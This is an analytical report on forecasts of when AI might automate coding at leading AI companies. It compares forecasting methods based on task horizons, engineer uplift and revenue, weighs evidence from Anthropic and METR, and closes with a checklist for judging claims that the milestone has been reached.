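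The shape of the curve can affect the forecast date far more than the threshold does. Kwa reported in a February 2026 note for METR that one parameter of the AI Futures Project's model, which sets whether successive doublings get easier, could by itself move the forecast for AC from 2028 to 2049. That shift is 18 times as large as the one produced by Lifland's 125-fold change in the threshold.

A delay of 21 years is possible partly because the inputs to AI progress are unlikely to keep growing so fast. After 2030, computing power in Kwa's own model follows a path close to the AI Futures Project's. It doubles in a year at the start of the 2030s, but by 2058 it grows by only 25% a year, a rate at which doubling takes just over three years. If horizon doublings never get easier, the last few may fall in this slow period and take years each, but if they do get easier, AI reaches the threshold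 before the slowdown has much effect.

Kokotajlo found a smaller but still large effect in December 2025. Replacing his superexponential curve with a plain exponential, and changing nothing else, delayed AC by five years to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024 brought it back to 2030. But his threshold depends on the assumption that horizons eventually become infinite. Someone who rejects the superexponential curve may therefore need a different threshold too, and changing only one of them could be misleading.

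Kwa's model does not use time horizons. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model, and its median date for 99% automation is 2032. Kwa found that only a combination of very slow automation and steeply diminishing returns would push that date past 2036. The range is much narrower, but this is partly because the model assumes that capabilities don't grow superexponentially.

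### How the published dates moved

From April 2025 to November 2026, the forecasters' dates moved later and then earlier again. The table gives their overall judgements except where noted. SAR stands for superhuman AI researcher, the later milestone that also requires research taste.

| Published | Milestone | Lifland's median | Kokotajlo's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
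| April 2025 | SC | 2030 | – | – |
| May 2025 | SC | February 2029 and March 2030 (two models) | – | Model |
| December 2025 | AC | Early 2032 | Late 2029 | New model and milestone |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2030 | Mid-2028 | Faster trend |
| August 2026 | AC | January 2030 | November 2027 | Methods that don't use horizons |
| November 2026 | SAR | During 2027 | During 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

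The May 2025 figures are no later than the one above them only because they are model results. A month earlier, the same two models gave Lifland August 2027 and December 2028. He chose 2030 as his overall median because he expected the models to contain mistakes, and he later said 2030 looked more accurate than the models' results.

The December 2025 forecast gave later dates mostly because it used a new model. The change of milestone from SC to AC doesn't explain the delay, since AC is easier to reach. To compare the models on the same milestone, the AI Futures Project used both to forecast SC, with Lifland's median settings and superexponential growth. The date moved from January 2027 under the old model to December 2031 under the new one.

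About two of those five years came from a smaller speed-up from AI before SC arrives. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the compute used for experiments as an input to research. Updated settings, mostly for horizon growth, accounted for the remaining year. Those settings presumably include Lifland's increase in the threshold from 10 years to 125, but more than half of that year came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than he had expected. The higher threshold therefore can't have changed the forecast much unless other changes offset its effect.

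Part of the two-year change came from fixing the programming error that had exaggerated this speed-up. If AI speeds up research 1.1 times today and an SC would speed it up 8.5 times, the forecasters meant the speed-up halfway to an SC to be 1.87, but their code made it 3.06. Changing the threshold from one year to ten could move the forecast date less than this error did.

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates about a year and a half earlier, after switching to METR's enlarged suite and adding new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Only Kokotajlo changed his threshold, from three years to one, yet Lifland's date moved by a similar amount.

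Lifland's test allows a rough estimate of how much each change moved Kokotajlo's date. Lowering the threshold from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about three months at two months each. If changing the doubling time by half a month moves the date by four months, then cutting it by a month and a half moves the date by about a year. The faster trend therefore probably mattered about four times as much as the lower threshold.

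By August, the forecasters were relying less on horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that this was because the threshold was unclear and because people disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend is. They added forecasts based on company revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers, and were surprised that all three methods gave similar dates.

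Their ranges remained very wide. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland and colleagues specified that these dates assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Earlier forecasts were vague about this, so some of the apparent change since April may come from the forecasters answering a slightly different question.

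Another check doesn't need a threshold. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared events with the AI 2027 scenario and found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. By July, the estimated pace had risen to about 75%.

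### The November 2026 forecast

The newest dates are for a different milestone, the SAR. On November 10, 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that an SAR will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given an SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

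Their 2027 forecast did not come from choosing a shorter horizon. The biggest single reason for it was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The forecast still affects coding because, under the AI Futures Project's earlier definition, an SAR must also qualify as an AC. If an SAR is likely by the end of 2027, an AC is at least as likely by then. Kokotajlo's AC median was already November 2027, so it need not have changed much. Lifland's was January 2030, so it must have moved about two years earlier. That is well over the 14 months that raising the threshold from one year to 125 years adds to the forecast date.

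Other writers think the forecasters went too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Mowshowitz also warns that people often mean different things when they talk about timelines. Someone who compares "2027" with Lifland's January 2030, for example, is comparing an SAR with an AC.

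Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that faster AI research at Anthropic is weak evidence that AI will soon outperform experts in every field, because progress elsewhere may depend on data that is slow to collect. That objection doesn't affect the coding milestones, but Tadepalli's other point does. Much of the acceleration may come from having more computing power for experiments. If so, AI's own contribution is smaller than the forecasters assumed, and the faster pace is weaker evidence that AI is close to replacing a company's engineers.

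## Judging the milestone without a task horizon

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project gave most weight to a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. Its forecasters turned to this method, which needs no task horizon, because there was no agreement on which horizon, if any, would mark an automated coder. Uplift describes the engineers' work directly, although it is harder to measure than a horizon.

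### Three numbers

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters track the excess over 1 and assume that it grows exponentially. The wait for an AC is then

$$T=d\,\log_2\frac{U_{\text{AC}}-1}{U_{\text{now}}-1}$$

where $U_{\text{now}}$ is today's uplift, $U_{\text{AC}}$ is the uplift at which an AC arrives, and $d$ is the time in which the excess doubles. Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2, 20 and five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. His published median was about six months earlier, partly because the full model makes the doublings speed up as AI gets close to the milestone.

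Kokotajlo's uplift estimate of 2 is a compromise between very different figures. He treats 1.04, from a METR study of software developers, as something like a lower bound. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4. Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7 for all labour in AI research, and the figure for coding alone is presumably higher. Kokotajlo's figure of five months is also a compromise. The survey data suggested about three and a half, but Lifland and Greenblatt both felt that uplift was growing more slowly, and he partly deferred to them.

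Lifland and Halstead trust the model's output less than Kokotajlo does. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and for training data that may be slow to produce. With Halstead's settings, the model gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this overconfident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%.

### Why an AC would mean a 20-fold speed-up

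An AC matches the human staff by itself. If it had the same strengths and weaknesses as the engineers, the two together would do twice the work of either, so the uplift at AC would be 2. Kokotajlo estimates that engineers already have that much uplift.

The forecasters expect a much larger number because AI skills are uneven. In their full model, AI takes over coding tasks roughly in order of difficulty, and an AC arrives when AI can do the last of them. By then, the engineers have been working only on the few tasks left for a while, so the company's coding is already very fast. The model's median uplift at that point is 32. In Kwa's simpler model of automation, a 32-fold speed-up would mean people still do about 3% of the work.

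Kokotajlo uses an uplift of 20 instead of 32 because the full model doesn't account for inefficient solutions. An AI might need ten times as much effort as an engineer for the hardest tasks and still complete them. A company could then manage without engineers a little sooner, at a lower uplift.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog thought the milestone could easily come before or after engineers reached a speedup of 32. Managers might start giving work straight to AI well before then, or they might still prefer to ask a person when the best engineers were far beyond 32. Both are possible because the speedup at the milestone depends on how hard the last few tasks are, and nobody has seen an AI do them.

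### The revenue method

In the third method, the forecasters relate the leading AI developer's annual revenue to the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this curve, allow for slower growth, and guess what the leading company's revenue would be when it had just reached AC.

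Their median growth rate is between fivefold and sevenfold a year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows why the rate is hard to choose. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total revenue depends more and more on whether Anthropic can keep up its pace. At sixfold a year, setting the revenue threshold ten times too high pushes the forecast date back by 15 months.

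Anyone can look up a public company's revenue, unlike uplift. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company reserves for customers. It includes money from lawyers and salespeople who use AI but don't write code.

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because the three methods' dates agreed. But the same people chose the inputs to all three, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but disclose that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift values.

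### What engineers report and what trials measure

The survey evidence comes from two rounds at Anthropic. In September 2025, a group chosen for being among the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool reported a median uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In April 2026, staff reported a geometric mean uplift of 4 with Claude Mythos Preview. The uplift in excess of 1 grew from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, or 3.6 doublings at under two months each. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend.

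A median from heavy users and a geometric mean from another group are not quite the same measurement. The first figure is also so close to 1 that a small error in it greatly changes the number of doublings, which is a bigger problem. If the true uplift in September 2025 was 1.1, the excess over 1 doubled almost five times in those seven months, compared with two and a half times if it was 1.5.

Kokotajlo accepts that employees probably exaggerate, but argues that this affects the doubling time only if the exaggeration has grown. That is true if they always exaggerate the excess over 1 by the same proportion, but not if they exaggerate their whole speed. If everyone reports a speed a quarter higher than the real one, the reported 1.25 was really 1, meaning no uplift, and the reported 4 was really 3.2. The excess then grew from zero to 2.2, and growth from zero has no doubling time.

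METR has repeatedly warned against relying on such answers. In its review of a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

Its doubts go back to a randomised trial in early 2025. METR took real tasks from open-source projects and randomly chose which ones developers could use AI on. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools explains part of this, and Anthropic's engineers have plenty of experience, but the trial showed that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

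METR later repeated the study with newer tools, and this time found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR (2026) thinks this is probably a lower bound, because developers held back the tasks on which they most expected AI to help, and some of the keenest AI users did not take part. The pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50, though METR thinks the developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more.

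Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would cut four of them to 15 minutes but make no difference to the other six. The ten tasks take seven hours with AI instead of ten, an uplift of 1.43. If the developer won't risk having to do those four without AI and submits only the other six, the trial measures an uplift of 1. METR believes only a minority of tasks and developers were missing, so the real bias may be smaller, but it will grow as fewer people agree to work without AI.

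Even an accurate measure of speed can overstate how much value AI adds. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) distinguished speed (how much less time tasks take) from value (what respondents and their teams would consider worthwhile). People are tempted to do extra tasks that AI is good at. For example, an engineer might spend 30 hours of the week on ordinary work at the usual speed and 10 hours on dashboards that AI builds 20 times as fast. Without AI, the dashboards would have taken 200 hours and the whole week's work 230, so the speed uplift is 230/40, or 5.75. But if each of those 200 hours is worth only 5% as much as an hour of ordinary work, the week's value is the same as before.

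Epoch AI had language models, rather than engineers, estimate how long the work in OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken an engineer without AI. The estimates suggest rising uplift, but Epoch warns that they are noisy and are not causal evidence, because nobody did the same work without AI for comparison.

### A firmer threshold and a softer starting point

The table shows the simple method's estimates of the time needed to reach an AC from different starting uplifts. The first two uplifts are the ends of the range from METR's later study, followed by Kokotajlo's estimate and the figure from the Anthropic survey.

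| Uplift now | To 20x, doubling every 5 months | To 32x, doubling every 5 months | To 20x, doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 months | 48 months | 31 months |
| 1.2 | 33 months | 36 months | 23 months |
| 2 | 21 months | 25 months | 15 months |
| 4 | 13 months | 17 months | 9 months |

The uplift threshold is clearly better than the horizon threshold in that its exact value affects the timing less. Raising it from 20 to 32 adds only three and a half months. Raising it from 5 to 100 would add less than two years, whereas the shortest and longest published horizon thresholds are almost four years apart at a constant pace.

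Changing the starting uplift from the survey's 4 to the trial's 1.04 adds 31 months, as much as raising the horizon threshold from one year to 125 years at a steady 4.5 months per doubling. Much of the guesswork has therefore moved from the end of the calculation to the beginning. This is still an improvement, because better studies could measure today's uplift more precisely, whereas no study of today's models can show what horizon an AC will need.

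The trend could also break before it reaches the threshold. Halstead thinks the last obstacle to an AC may be what he calls "epistemics and alignment", which can be read as whether the AI judges its own work soundly and does what people meant. Weakness in these areas has already limited uplift, so the trend partly accounts for it. But if these qualities improve more slowly than technical skill, engineers will spend a growing share of their time checking the AI's work, and uplift will grow more slowly than it has.

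### How much code Claude writes

Companies publish simpler figures than uplift. *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, up from single digits before February 2025. In a securities filing, Anthropic put the share for September above 90%. A further rise to 99% would add very little evidence of an AC, since engineers still direct and review the work.

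The amount of code is more informative, up to a point. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in earlier years. Kwa (2026) worked out what this implies about a researcher's total output. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

$$U=M^{\beta}=8^{0.5}\approx2.8$$

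where $M$ is the growth in code and $\beta$ is the share of time that coding used to take. The answer hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for other work. Over a wide range of assumptions it stays between 2.75 and 2.91. Kwa then lowered it to about 2.5, because AI may write longer programs for the same purpose and people ask for code they barely need.

The AI Futures Project's method requires the speed-up on coding itself, which ranges from about 5 to 23 under the same assumptions. The speed-up is huge if code is useless without more of everything else, because researchers must then have moved their time to other work while still producing so much code. A modest speed-up is enough if extra code is a good substitute for other work, since researchers must then be spending most of their time coding.

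The convenient result for total output also disappears as the amount of code grows. In the October filing, Anthropic reported more than 45 times as much code per engineer as in 2024. Putting 45 into Kwa's equations gives a researcher uplift of 3.7 to 12 and a coding speed-up of 23 to 550. These ranges are not estimates, but they show that counting lines stops being useful at about the level where an AC becomes a serious possibility.

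### How much research Claude leads

An AC has to do the work without engineers, so a measure of who leads the work is more relevant. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's part in its internal work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents for July. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" is one step below full autonomy, meaning that AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. More than 90% of the work was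 at least collaborative, but none was fully autonomous.

Whether an AC needs the top rating depends on who supervises it. If Claude led all the coding, and research scientists and managers could supervise it, Anthropic might have an AC even if no task were fully autonomous. Anthropic would not have one if supervising Claude required an engineer's knowledge of the code. The 26% also covers choosing and interpreting experiments, so the share for coding alone may be higher. A breakdown by type of work, rated by someone other than Claude, would be much better evidence.

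Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. A jump from 1% to 26% in six months makes that believable, but the last few per cent could take longer than all the rest.

Supervision already limits how much Anthropic gets from its agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting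 for a person.

A judgement about AC depends on why the agents were waiting for people. If people nearly always approve what the agents propose, the company could remove the wait by changing its rules, but if people often correct the proposals, the agents still depend on them. Hiring evidence is similarly ambiguous. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic has been filling a smaller share of junior technical positions, which is consistent with AI replacing beginners' work but is weak evidence about whether the company could do without its senior engineers.

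### METR's assessment of Anthropic

No outsider has seen more of this than METR. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's headline finding of a doubled pace is based on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, where scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

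Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its guess that AI caused most of the acceleration rests largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the pace of progress has doubled, researchers' labour must have sped up by far more. Doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. That takes computing power for experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly 10 because ideas get harder to find as researchers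 use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. The estimate of 10 is far from certain, since Greenblatt's formula, which Kwa uses, requires only a 3.5-fold speed-up in labour to double the pace.

If uplift were 10, Kokotajlo's threshold of 20 would be only about five months away. But METR found that AI could not make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". Those contributions require ideas as well as code, so this finding does not strictly rule out an AC, but it is the best public evidence against one. If uplift is near 10 and AI still depends on people for the most important work, the threshold may be well above 20.

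Even with all the data, it was hard to judge whether Anthropic had reached its own safety threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress plausibly caused by AI. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

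On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The announcement is a reason to expect an AC sooner, but it is not evidence that one exists.

### A checklist for claims that the milestone has arrived

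1. Is the claim about coding, about all AI research, or about the speed of progress? Only a claim that AI can replace the engineers is a claim about an AC.
2. Has it happened, or does the company expect it to? If it has happened, find out whether the model is one that outsiders can test.
3. What did engineers still do last month? A list of the occasions when one had to step in is worth more than any percentage of code. Guidance from researchers and managers is allowed.
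4. Has any team tried working without engineers? A company could let one team rely on AI alone for three months and have engineers elsewhere stay out of it.
5. Does the comparison use engineers working without AI, and how much computing power did the AI need? A system that wins by using a third of the company's chips is not an AC.
6. Did the work include vague requests, large old codebases and systems that can fail months later? Someone should have gone back to check.
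7. Where does any speed-up figure come from? For a survey, ask who answered and whether they meant speed or value. For a trial, ask which people and tasks were missing.
8. Who made the judgement, and who else has seen the evidence? A rating by the company's own model counts for less than one by an outside evaluator, and an evaluator's verdict counts for more when the evidence is public.
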